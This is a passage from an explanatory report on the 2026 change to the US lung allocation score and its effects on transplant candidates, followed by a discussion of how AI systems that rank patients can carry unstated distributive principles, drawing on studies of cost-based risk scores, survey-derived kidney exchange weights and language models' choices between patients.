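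The skipped candidates' places on the list offer some evidence of whether coordinators were mostly rescuing lungs that nobody wanted. On about 75% of match runs, a hospital accepts the lungs within the first 25 places. If most skips were rescues, they would tend to occur far down the list, after many refusals. HRSA found that most occur near the top. The procurement representative replied that a rescue can also start near the top, because a hospital that backs out late is often first or second on the list.

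Both accounts are plausible, and the records apparently do not show which is correct. In a public comment that the OPTN published in July 2026, the procurement organization Infinite Legacy asked for new codes to record late refusals. Until those codes exist, the early skips are evidence against the claim that skipping is generally a last resort, but not against the claim that it sometimes is.

The fall in skipping that began in late 2025 may provide a better test. If skipping had been preventing much waste, the share of lungs that went unused should have risen as skipping declined. The OPTN plans to track unused lungs and treats August 5, 2025 to May 6, 2026 as a separate period of increased awareness, so its reports should show whether this happened.

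Some shortcuts are legitimate if the rule provides for them. An expedited placement variance lets procurement organizations try faster ways to place organs if the board approves and publishes each protocol and sets a time limit. In September 2025 the OPTN's executive committee recommended extending the variance to the end of 2026 (OPTN, 2025). An attendee at the October meeting said the aim was a 0% rate of out-of-sequence allocation, with justified cases no longer counted as violations. Relabelling those cases would lower the rate without changing who gets an organ. Even so, a shortcut with published conditions is fairer than one a coordinator improvises, because patients can find out about it and auditors can check it.

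### HRSA's directive and the pause on other organs

In February 2025 HRSA directed the OPTN to deal with allocation out of sequence, and it paused work on composite scores for other organs. The OPTN set up a workgroup to define an organ offer, oversee compliance, and design an expedited route for kidneys that are hard to place. Nobody can count skipped candidates consistently without agreeing on when a candidate has had an offer. The work has been slow. A year and a half after the directive, the board's agenda for August 20, 2026 (OPTN, 2026) still listed the policy on offers as something to prepare for public comment in September.

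The dispute over lungs also delayed composite scores for kidneys and livers. This pause makes sense if the scores cause patients to be skipped, because extending them to other organs would spread the problem. If they don't, the pause delays any benefit the scores could bring patients, and deaths on the lung waiting list fell after the lung score was introduced.

### How the 2023 lung score came under suspicion

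In October 2025 the lung committee was preparing a plan to improve access for candidates with type O blood, who were still waiting longer than others after the 2023 correction. HRSA then reported that skipping had increased alongside the 2023 score. On October 16 the board told the committee to simplify lung allocation first, because it thought skipping might stop a blood type policy from working as intended.

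HRSA theorized that the score had made the match run too complicated. The score lets lungs travel farther, so candidates from more hospitals appear near the top. The median number of hospitals with a candidate in the first 25 places rose from about 8 before the score to 15 after it. Skipping was more common when more hospitals had candidates in those places.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. The number of hospitals was only slightly higher on match runs where a candidate was skipped. The median time between the first and last electronic notifications was shorter after 2023 than before. A committee member also pointed out that the deadlines apply to each candidate, so 20 candidates can take more than ten hours whether they are at 4 hospitals or 15. On that view, the sensible remedy is to contact several hospitals at once, which some members supported.

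The best evidence for HRSA's position is that compliance fell in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it changed little. This regional difference is more persuasive than a before-and-after comparison, because a nationwide cause, such as the growth in donors, should have affected the West too. It is still not conclusive, because if a few procurement organizations account for most of the skipping, the pattern may reflect their locations. One member also noticed from HRSA's own graphs that compliance dips temporarily whenever the rules change for any organ.

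On October 30 the committee said it opposed any change expected to raise deaths on the waiting list. It asked the OPTN to investigate the organizations that often skip early. It also asked the OPTN to speed up measures the board had already approved, including filters that stop hospitals from receiving offers they would never accept. Some of those measures were waiting for approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

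### The options the committee modelled

The committee first simulated a higher weight on placement efficiency with the distance scales unchanged. Travel fell, but deaths on the list were likely to rise and type O candidates fell further behind. On November 17 it looked at three steeper scales, each paired with the weight that seemed to suit it best:

| Option | Weight on efficiency | Share of efficiency points left at 1,000 nautical miles | Hospitals in the first 25 places | Simulated deaths on the list |
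|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | half | 14 | stable |
| 2 | 15% | a quarter | 14 | slight rise, within the margin of error |
| 3, with full points up to 100 miles | 10% | a quarter | 15 | starting to rise |
| 4, no change | 10% | about 72% | 16 | – |

All three new scales cut the median distance by about 100 nautical miles. They also slightly reduced transplant rates for children, with the smallest reduction under the second option, and may have done the same for the shortest candidates. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients warned that short candidates, who are more often women, already had trouble getting lungs, and that also having type O blood makes it harder.

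The expected gain was modest even if HRSA's theory was right. Going from 16 hospitals to 14 would undo only about a quarter of the increase since 2023. The change was meant to reduce skipping, but the simulations did not forecast by how much. HRSA's representative noted that the model used data from 2024, when about 15% of lungs went out of sequence, so its small estimated effect on deaths was partly speculative. That is true, but the estimate could be too high or too low.

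By then the problem seemed to be shrinking. Staff had confirmed a fall in lungs allocated out of sequence in September, according to the minutes of November 13 (OPTN, 2025). Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged while they watched the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the second option and three abstained.

This second vote, nine in favour and none against, was closer to advice on how to limit the damage than to an endorsement. According to the board's record, the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that time.

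### The board's emergency vote

On November 20 the board adopted the second option by 30 votes to 2. It had heard that skipping had fallen across all organs and, for lungs, was approaching its level before the 2023 score (OPTN, 2025). Members discussed whether the improvement would last once people stopped watching so closely, and how the decision would affect restarting work on the other organs' scores. A HRSA representative had also told the committee that skipping exposed the OPTN to lawsuits and that legal costs were diverting money from patients.

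The worry about relapse is reasonable, because people often follow rules better when they are observed, and an organization that improved because HRSA is publishing its record may later relapse. This is also a reason to keep publishing the record. Skipping fell without a change in the number of hospitals near the top of the match run, which suggests that procurement organizations could mostly follow the existing order when they had enough reason to.

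The use of emergency power is harder to defend. It allowed the board to act before hearing from the public, but the change did not take effect until May 7, 2026, 168 days after the vote. OPTN (2026) reports that the executive committee was still waiting for implementation in February. Public comment ran from May 20 to July 3 (OPTN, 2026), and the delay was almost four times as long as that 44-day period. In 2023, the OPTN took comments before correcting the blood type points and still finished in less than half the time.

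The change raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight by about 5.6% of its value. Urgency and survival after the transplant fell from 25 points each to 23.61, and points for children fell from 20 to 18.89. The change also replaced the separate scales for travel and proximity with a single, steeper scale for distance. OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* explains that exceptions already granted keep the same percentage of the available points, so they shrink too. The change expires 12 months after it took effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

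### How the new distance scale works

The new scale is almost identical to the old pair up to 400 nautical miles and very different after that:

| Distance (nautical miles) | Share of efficiency points, old and new | Points, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88%, 88% | 8.8, 13.2 |
| 400 | 84%, 85% | 8.4, 12.8 |
| 800 | 77%, 45% | 7.7, 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 72%, 25% | 7.2, 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 38%, 19% | 3.8, 2.9 |

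A candidate 1,000 miles from the donor used to score about 1.3 points lower than an otherwise identical candidate 400 miles away, and now scores 9 points lower. Suppose two candidates differ only in urgency and distance, and the closer one, 400 miles away, is almost certain to survive the next year without a transplant. The candidate at 1,000 miles would have tied under the old rule with an expected survival of about 275 days, but would tie under the new rule only if it had fallen to about 102 days.

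The two lung candidates from the earlier example show what this can do. Candidate A has type O blood, is expected to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant and is 800 miles from the donor. Candidate B has type A blood, is expected to live 330 days and is 100 miles away. The 2023 rule put A first. The 2026 rule puts B first:

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 rule | 33.0 | 28.7 | 4.3 |
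| New weight, old distance scales | 35.4 | 32.0 | 3.4 |
| Old weight, new distance scale | 29.8 | 28.6 | 1.2 |
| 2026 rule | 30.6 | 31.9 | −1.3 |

Neither the new scale nor the new weight would have reversed the order alone. The new scale by itself cuts A's lead by more than three points, while the new weight cuts it by less than one. Yet most people heard about the change in weight, and the board mentioned only that in its resolution. A reader who saw that distance had gone from 10% to 15% of the score could not have known from this that A could now lose to B.

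Under the 2023 rule, A stayed ahead of B at any distance up to about 2,200 miles. A now falls behind B at about 714 miles. For this pair, the OPTN has restored the order that the 250-mile circle produced before the 2023 score replaced the circle, but without a hard boundary.

The change matters most for moderately ill patients like A. If A had only 20 days to live and nothing else changed, A would score about 47 and rank first at any distance. At the November 13 meeting, a committee member had worried about the group in between, people who were close to needing hospital care and likely to deteriorate. The urgency scale gives them few points until they are very ill, so their urgency points do little to offset a long distance.

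### Who is far from donors

Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) describes a study in the journal *CHEST* that measured how the change affects different parts of the country. Researchers used national records for 3,917 adult candidates at 61 hospitals to estimate each candidate's supply of biologically compatible donors, giving distant donors less weight, as the score does. Even before the change, hospitals in the West had about 30% less of this adjusted supply than hospitals in the Midwest.

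The researchers then applied the 2026 rule to the same candidates. The adjusted supply fell in every region, and the gaps between regions widened. In simulated match runs, 23.9% of the candidates who had ranked in the top ten no longer did. Type O candidates and others who are hard to match dropped further in the rankings than the rest.

The fall in every region follows almost automatically from giving distant donors less weight. It does not mean fewer transplants, because the number of donated lungs stays the same and each candidate who drops out of the first ten makes room for another. The widening gap is more important because it shows who loses to whom. Cleveland Clinic adds that the sickest patients may not be the first to get offers. Judging by the arithmetic above, distance will rarely be decisive for patients very close to death, and the 23.9% figure does not measure how ill the displaced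 candidates were.

Directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington cited the study in a joint comment asking the OPTN to revoke the change. They said the change more than doubles the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed hospitals and conflicts with the Final Rule. The second claim is less clear, because the Final Rule permits geography to count as far as other aims require, such as avoiding wasted organs, and also calls for procedures to promote compliance. The legal argument therefore depends, like the practical one, on whether sending lungs shorter distances reduces skipping, and the evidence on that is missing.

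### What patients and hospitals objected to

Patient groups objected early. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to HRSA and the OPTN on February 24, arguing that the skipping problem had largely resolved itself and that the board had overridden expert consensus. The foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* reports that it sent another letter in April, supported by 17 patient organizations, and later joined the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation in a campaign against the change.

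Many of the public comments repeat the foundation's points word for word, so their number reflects its organizing more than independent agreement. Comments that add new points are more useful. One came from the Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network, which represents people with a rare genetic disorder that causes severe bleeding and, in some forms, scarring of the lungs. Many of them need repeated platelet transfusions, which keep them alive but can leave them with antibodies against most donors. Those who develop these antibodies need lungs from a wide area, but the change gives them fewer points for antibodies and makes distance count for more. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-matching laboratory, noted that nobody had published modelling for patients with many antibodies.

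Procurement organizations were not enthusiastic either, although they stood to gain from simpler match runs. Infinite Legacy said that medical urgency should not be sacrificed for efficiency. LifeLink of Florida, whose executive director, Darren Lahrman, sits on the board, accepted the board's authority to overrule the committee but asked it to explain why it had done so.

Most of these objections concern the process, which matters here because the board knew so little, although a bad process can still produce a good rule. The simulated rise in deaths was too small to distinguish from chance, the board had no forecast of the effect on skipping, and the trend was already improving. Waiting three to six months, as several committee members wanted, would have had little downside and would have shown whether the improvement lasted. The OPTN did wait more than five months, but it did not use the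 time to reconsider.

### Whether proximity could slow the drift to sicker patients

Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution but commented in a personal capacity, criticized the change, then partly defended it. Sinha worries that lung allocation rewards extreme illness. More recipients now seem to be in hospital before their transplant, and programmes may be putting patients on life support who are already poor candidates. Giving distance more weight and urgency less would reduce hospitals' incentive to list patients who are close to death. Sinha expects that deaths on the waiting list may rise at first, but that patients could live longer from the onset of their disease because more of them would get lungs at a sensible stage.

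This is the most interesting argument for the change because it assumes that hospitals respond to the score, as they did to heart statuses. It also identifies a weakness in the usual statistics, which omit what happened before a patient joined the list.

The effect looks small, though. Under the 2023 rule, a candidate whose expected survival without a transplant fell from 200 days to 20 gained 17.4 points. Under the 2026 rule, the same decline adds 16.4 points, and a one-point difference would hardly deter a hospital tempted by the larger gain.

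Hospitals far from donors may even have the opposite incentive. A used to beat B at 200 days, but now has to decline to about 169 days to do so. Distant candidates must become sicker to get the same lungs, while nearby ones can get them sooner, so the change may move the tendency towards severe illness from one part of the country to another. The registry's representative raised the related possibility in November that hospitals might try to make up for their patients' lost access in ways that lead to more skipping. If the aim is to discourage extreme illness at transplant, flattening the urgency scale would do so more directly and treat every region alike.

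Sinha also defended the proportional cut to the other weights, and here the critics have a weaker case. Two candidates at the same distance from the donor keep the same order, because all their other points shrink by the same proportion. But those points count for less relative to distance. For adults who have never donated an organ, efficiency now makes up about 20% of the points they can get, up from 13%.

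### What happens next

The lung score was not on the board's open agendas for July or August 2026 (OPTN, 2026; August agenda). The temporary rule expires in May 2027 unless the board acts.

The monitoring plan is better than the decision it follows. The lung committee is due to get figures every month and a detailed report every three months, covering deaths, transplants and skipping by blood type, height, antibodies and region, and the number of hospitals near the top of the match run. A comparison with 2024 will probably make the new rule appear to have reduced skipping, because skipping fell before the rule took effect. The fairer baseline is the nine months before May 7, when procurement organizations already knew that HRSA was watching and the old distance scales still applied.

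## Specifying values for AI systems that allocate

The dispute over the 2026 lung rule was about published numbers, so critics could work out which candidates would lose under the formula and object. But an AI system can rank patients by a distributive principle that nobody has written down. It may learn the principle from examples of people's choices or from its training target, the quantity that developers train it to predict. Developers who pick a target for convenience may not notice that they are also choosing a principle.

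### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to decide which patients should get them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital.

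The product used a year of insurance claims to give each patient a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The score's stated purpose was to identify people with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict the cost of patients' care.

The model did not use race as an input, but when Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, the Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. This is because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two patients have the same four conditions. One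 sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other cannot get time off work for appointments and costs $7,200. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the $9,000 patient higher.

The score was well calibrated for cost, so checking its forecasts against actual costs would not have exposed the problem. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained new models in the same way on different targets and compared the patients each ranked in the top 3%. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted cost.

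Obermeyer and colleagues found a larger figure in a separate simulation, in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation used patients' actual health, which would not be available to a model in advance, it is a better measure of how large the disparity was than of what a new target would achieve.

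The choice to predict cost was understandable. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurers already hold the data, and an evaluation of the ten most widely used products judged them by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that wanted only to reduce spending could defend this target, although predicting avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, would serve that aim better. But hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need, and the software used cost to measure need. Like the UK liver score's five-year limit, neither step looks like a choice of distributive principle, but both affected who got help.

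Doctors made the final decision for most patients, and they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores would have made it 26.9%.

### Turning survey answers into weights

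Other researchers have deliberately tried to learn a principle from people, using kidney exchange as their test case. In a kidney exchange, two or more patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors so that each patient gets a compatible kidney. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to find the best set of swaps, and committees often decide how much weight each patient gets. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) describe those weights as often opaque and ad hoc, and try to derive them from the public instead.

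The researchers first asked 100 people online which features of a patient an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Eighty named age as something to consider, 53 behaviour that affects health, 44 general health and only 18 dependants. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably inflated its total. Another 289 people then chose between invented patients who differed in the three most popular features. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. These combinations made eight kinds of patient, and each participant judged all 28 possible pairs.

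To turn the answers into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. It finds the scores (p) that best fit this equation:

Chance that people choose patient i over patient j = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
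| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

By these scores, about 60% of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks, since 0.103 ÷ (0.103 + 0.070) is 0.60. A simpler version of the model gives each feature its own multiplier. Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and the cancer by 0.291. (The published table seems to print several of these results beside the wrong patients, because the multiplication works only if they go in a different order.)

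Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that achieve it. Suppose a patient with type A blood has a type B donor, and two type B patients each have a type A donor. Only one of the type B patients can take part in a swap, and the scores determine which. No survey respondent was asked whether one high-scoring patient should come before two low-scoring ones, so the responses gave no basis for letting the scores reduce the number of transplants.

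In 20 simulations of five years each, the algorithm without scores matched about 62% of patients of each kind. With the scores, the overall share matched stayed the same, but the highest-scoring kind was matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Nearly all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

The size of the scores hardly mattered. Freedman and colleagues replaced them with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and got almost the same matches. The matches therefore don't depend on treating a healthy 70-year-old's transplant as worth 7% of a 30-year-old's, which would be hard to defend. But because the size of the scores has so little effect, a tie-break can turn a mild preference into a strict one. About 40% of people would have preferred the 70-year-old light drinker to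 the 30-year-old heavy drinker, but the algorithm picks the 30-year-old every time the two compete for one place.

Freedman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and say that doctors, patients and policymakers would have to help set the weights before anyone used it. That caution is justified because respondents penalised past drinking more heavily than cancer, and popularity does not justify a criterion here any more than it did in the lung committee's weighting exercise.

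### Whether people's judgements are steady enough to learn

Surveying people once assumes that they would give the same answers next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) cast doubt on this by giving a small group the same kidney allocation choices in ten sessions. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger test in which 404 people completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

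Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years of life gained, time waited, child dependants, drinking and violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

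Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers to predict that person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were steady in both. Predictions for the shifting group generally got worse as more time passed after training.

This is a serious problem for a system that tries to copy one person's values, but a smaller one for weights that come from hundreds of people. Random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so they would not overturn a large majority for the younger patient. They could more easily overturn a 60–40 split, and if everybody's views shifted the same way, the changes would not cancel out.

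It is also unclear which changes in people's answers a system should follow. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Their earlier answers are better evidence of their values if they had become tired, but the later ones are better if they had been working out what mattered to them. We can't tell which happened from their choices alone, which is a reason to also ask people why they chose as they did.

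For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about choosing between patients. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. For example, someone might ignore up to two drinks a day but object strongly to five, whereas a single weight per drink would penalise the first drink as much as the fifth. Some interviewees considered only a few features, and some counted how many features favoured each patient. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six lacked confidence in some of their decisions.

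These findings count against simple weighted sums more than against learning in general. A written score can handle thresholds with a rating scale, as the lung score does for urgency, and a learned model can include them too. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds models from decision rules like those people described, and reports that the models predict kidney choices with high accuracy and show more clearly how each choice was made. Some of its data came from five simulated decision-makers with fixed rules, which are easier to predict than people, who may change their minds.

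### Language models that choose between patients

A large language model gets its priorities from its training text and from the feedback developers use to shape its answers, rather than from a table of points for urgency or waiting time. It acquires some of these priorities without anyone noticing. Researchers can look for them by asking the model to choose between patients.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) described two patients to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. The models mostly agreed with people when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, and favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They disagreed with people more when features conflicted. In the 28 comparisons from Freedman and colleagues' survey,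 people generally put age ahead of drinking, but many models did the reverse, and the two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever else differed. In other scenarios the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to hours of work after the transplant, and less to time waited.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In a set of 14 scenarios, people chose the less popular patient about 17% of the time, while each model did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin, which people used in most scenarios and the models rarely used. An allocation rule should give patients with the same facts the same result, as MELD is guaranteed to do. The objection to the models is that they uniformly apply an order of priorities that nobody adopted.

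Further training on 3,960 human decisions made four smaller models' choices more like people's. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of people's choices to 77%. But a decision tree, a simple model that can be read as a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% on the same data. The trained models also chose to flip a coin more often, though mostly in cases where the people had not.

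Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, and got nearly the opposite result on lotteries. Their prompt described two patients who needed a kidney and had the same prospects, but one had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs before stopping. The model could choose either patient or decide randomly. In an earlier study that asked people the same questions, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history. The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials.

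In a related set of questions, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost exactly the human average of 4.42. But they considered it unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, rating the unfairness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2025 study to the scenario, in which the patients differed only in a fact that most models would not act on. Changing the wording to "flip a coin" made no difference. Their explanation is reasonable, but Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies, so some of the contrast could come from differences between older and newer models.

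A model that disagrees with most people isn't necessarily wrong. When two patients have equal need and equal prospects, a lottery is close to what Persad and colleagues recommend, and the US kidney formula doesn't deduct points for past drinking. The models' disagreement with each other is more worrying. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, while GPT-5.4-mini chose the other patient about a fifth of the time. A hospital that changed model suppliers could unintentionally change its distributive principle.

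The same model can also respond differently to the same facts. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 to divide priority between two patients, one of whom had a slightly better chance of successful treatment. They then asked again, adding one sentence, for example that the other patient came from a lower-income background. In 16 of the 32 combinations of model and attribute, the effect of the added sentence depended on whether the model could see its own earlier answer. Chance alone would produce one or two such results. No transplant committee would knowingly approve a formula whose rankings depended on whether it had already scored the same patients.

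*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that the values models favour also depend on how the prompt describes the decision-maker. When a committee was deciding about patients with rare diseases, the models favoured justice, which they tended to treat more as equal shares than as priority for the severely ill. When an individual or a clinical team was deciding, the models gave more weight to the patient's wishes and welfare.

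All these experiments use short invented cases, so they are weak evidence of how a model would rank real patients inside a hospital's software, with full records and detailed instructions. The newest models they cover date from April 2026, and companies have released others since. A hospital considering such a system would need to repeat the tests with its own prompt and the exact model it planned to use, and again after every update.

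### How the three routes compare

The table compares the three routes on five tests.

| Test | Written rule | Learned from choices | Unnoticed in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read the principle? | Yes, with some effort | Yes if the model has a few weights, no if it is a large network | Only by asking what the target really measures |
| Can a patient contest it? | Yes, if there is an appeal or a public consultation | The data, yes; the survey behind the weights, hardly | Rarely, since the patient doesn't know it is there |
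| Can its weight change alone? | Yes | Yes if each feature has its own weight; otherwise developers must retrain the model | No, developers need a new target |
| Can its effects be simulated? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone with access to the data |
| Who answers for it? | The body that adopted it | The body that adopted it, though it can point to the survey | Unclear between the developer and the hospital |

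A published rule can still do poorly on these tests. Sarah Meredith had no way to appeal against the UK's published liver score. But critics of that score and of the 2026 lung rule could identify the fault and ask a particular body to correct it.

A Black patient who narrowly missed a place in the care management programme would have had much less basis for a challenge. The claims data and the cost forecast could both be correct, in which case an appeal that looked for a mistake would find none. There was also no weight on spending that anyone could reduce. Obermeyer and colleagues could diagnose the fault only because they had the software's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, and outsiders seldom get all three for a commercial product.

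Weights learned from people's choices can work nearly as well as written ones if the model is simple. With Freedman and colleagues' multipliers, for example, a committee could reduce the penalty for drinking without changing the weight on age. But the survey respondents spent an average of seven minutes on the task and received a dollar each, and nobody could sensibly hold them accountable for who gets a kidney. A body that adopts their answers has made the choice itself and should defend it as its own.

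Language models have most of the problems of an allocation system with an unnoticed distributive principle, but anyone with access can question them, so a hospital can at least look for a hidden preference before using one. A model's pattern of choices over many cases is stronger evidence of such a preference than its explanation of a choice.

### The case for learned models

Written formulas are easy to read partly because they leave so much out, and some predict badly, as SOFA did during the pandemic. OPOM, the machine-learning model for livers, led to fewer deaths than MELD in simulations. If a model that nobody could read saved more lives, insisting on a readable one would mean that some patients died without knowing that the other model could have saved them. According to Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, supporters of AI in moral decisions also argue that it could work faster and at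 larger scale, adapt to the values of the people it serves, and make up for the limits of human attention. The care management study gives them some support, since a model with a better target would have found more sick Black patients than the doctors did.

This is a strong argument for learned forecasts but a much weaker one for learned values, which no forecast can settle. A transplant service can use a complicated model for the forecast and a written rule for the weights. The lung score already has this structure, though its statistical models are simpler. The UK liver score goes further by basing its ranking of the patients it covers entirely on survival curves that statisticians fitted to past records. In a broad sense, learned models therefore already set a national ranking. Where the aim is to copy people's preferences, the result for Qwen-3-14B suggests that a complicated model may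 perform no better than one that people can read.

Forecasts and values are not perfectly separate, as the use of cost in care management shows. Errors are also harder to find in a complicated forecast, particularly when outsiders cannot test it as they tested the UK liver score. The evidence for OPOM comes from simulation, and simulation misled the lung committee about type O candidates. These are reasons to test a learned forecast carefully before using it, but not to reject one that passes.

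Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people, who took a similar position. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

### Triage under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems among its high-risk uses of AI. It does not name organ allocation, although an entry on eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare, might cover some of it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Under the Act's recitals, the Act should not cover software that only carries out rules defined by people. A simple points rule could therefore fall outside the Act, while a learned model that did the same job would fall within it.

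The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk systems embedded in products have until August 2, 2028, and the delay is meant to give companies time to get the technical standards and guidelines they need (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Other laws, such as those on medical devices and data protection, apply in the meantime.

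The documentation duty could do the most to expose an unnoticed distributive principle, if it requires developers to state what their model predicts and why that is a fair measure of need. Human oversight alone may achieve less. The doctors in the care management programme could overrule the score for most patients, but they could not easily see that it measured spending instead of illness.
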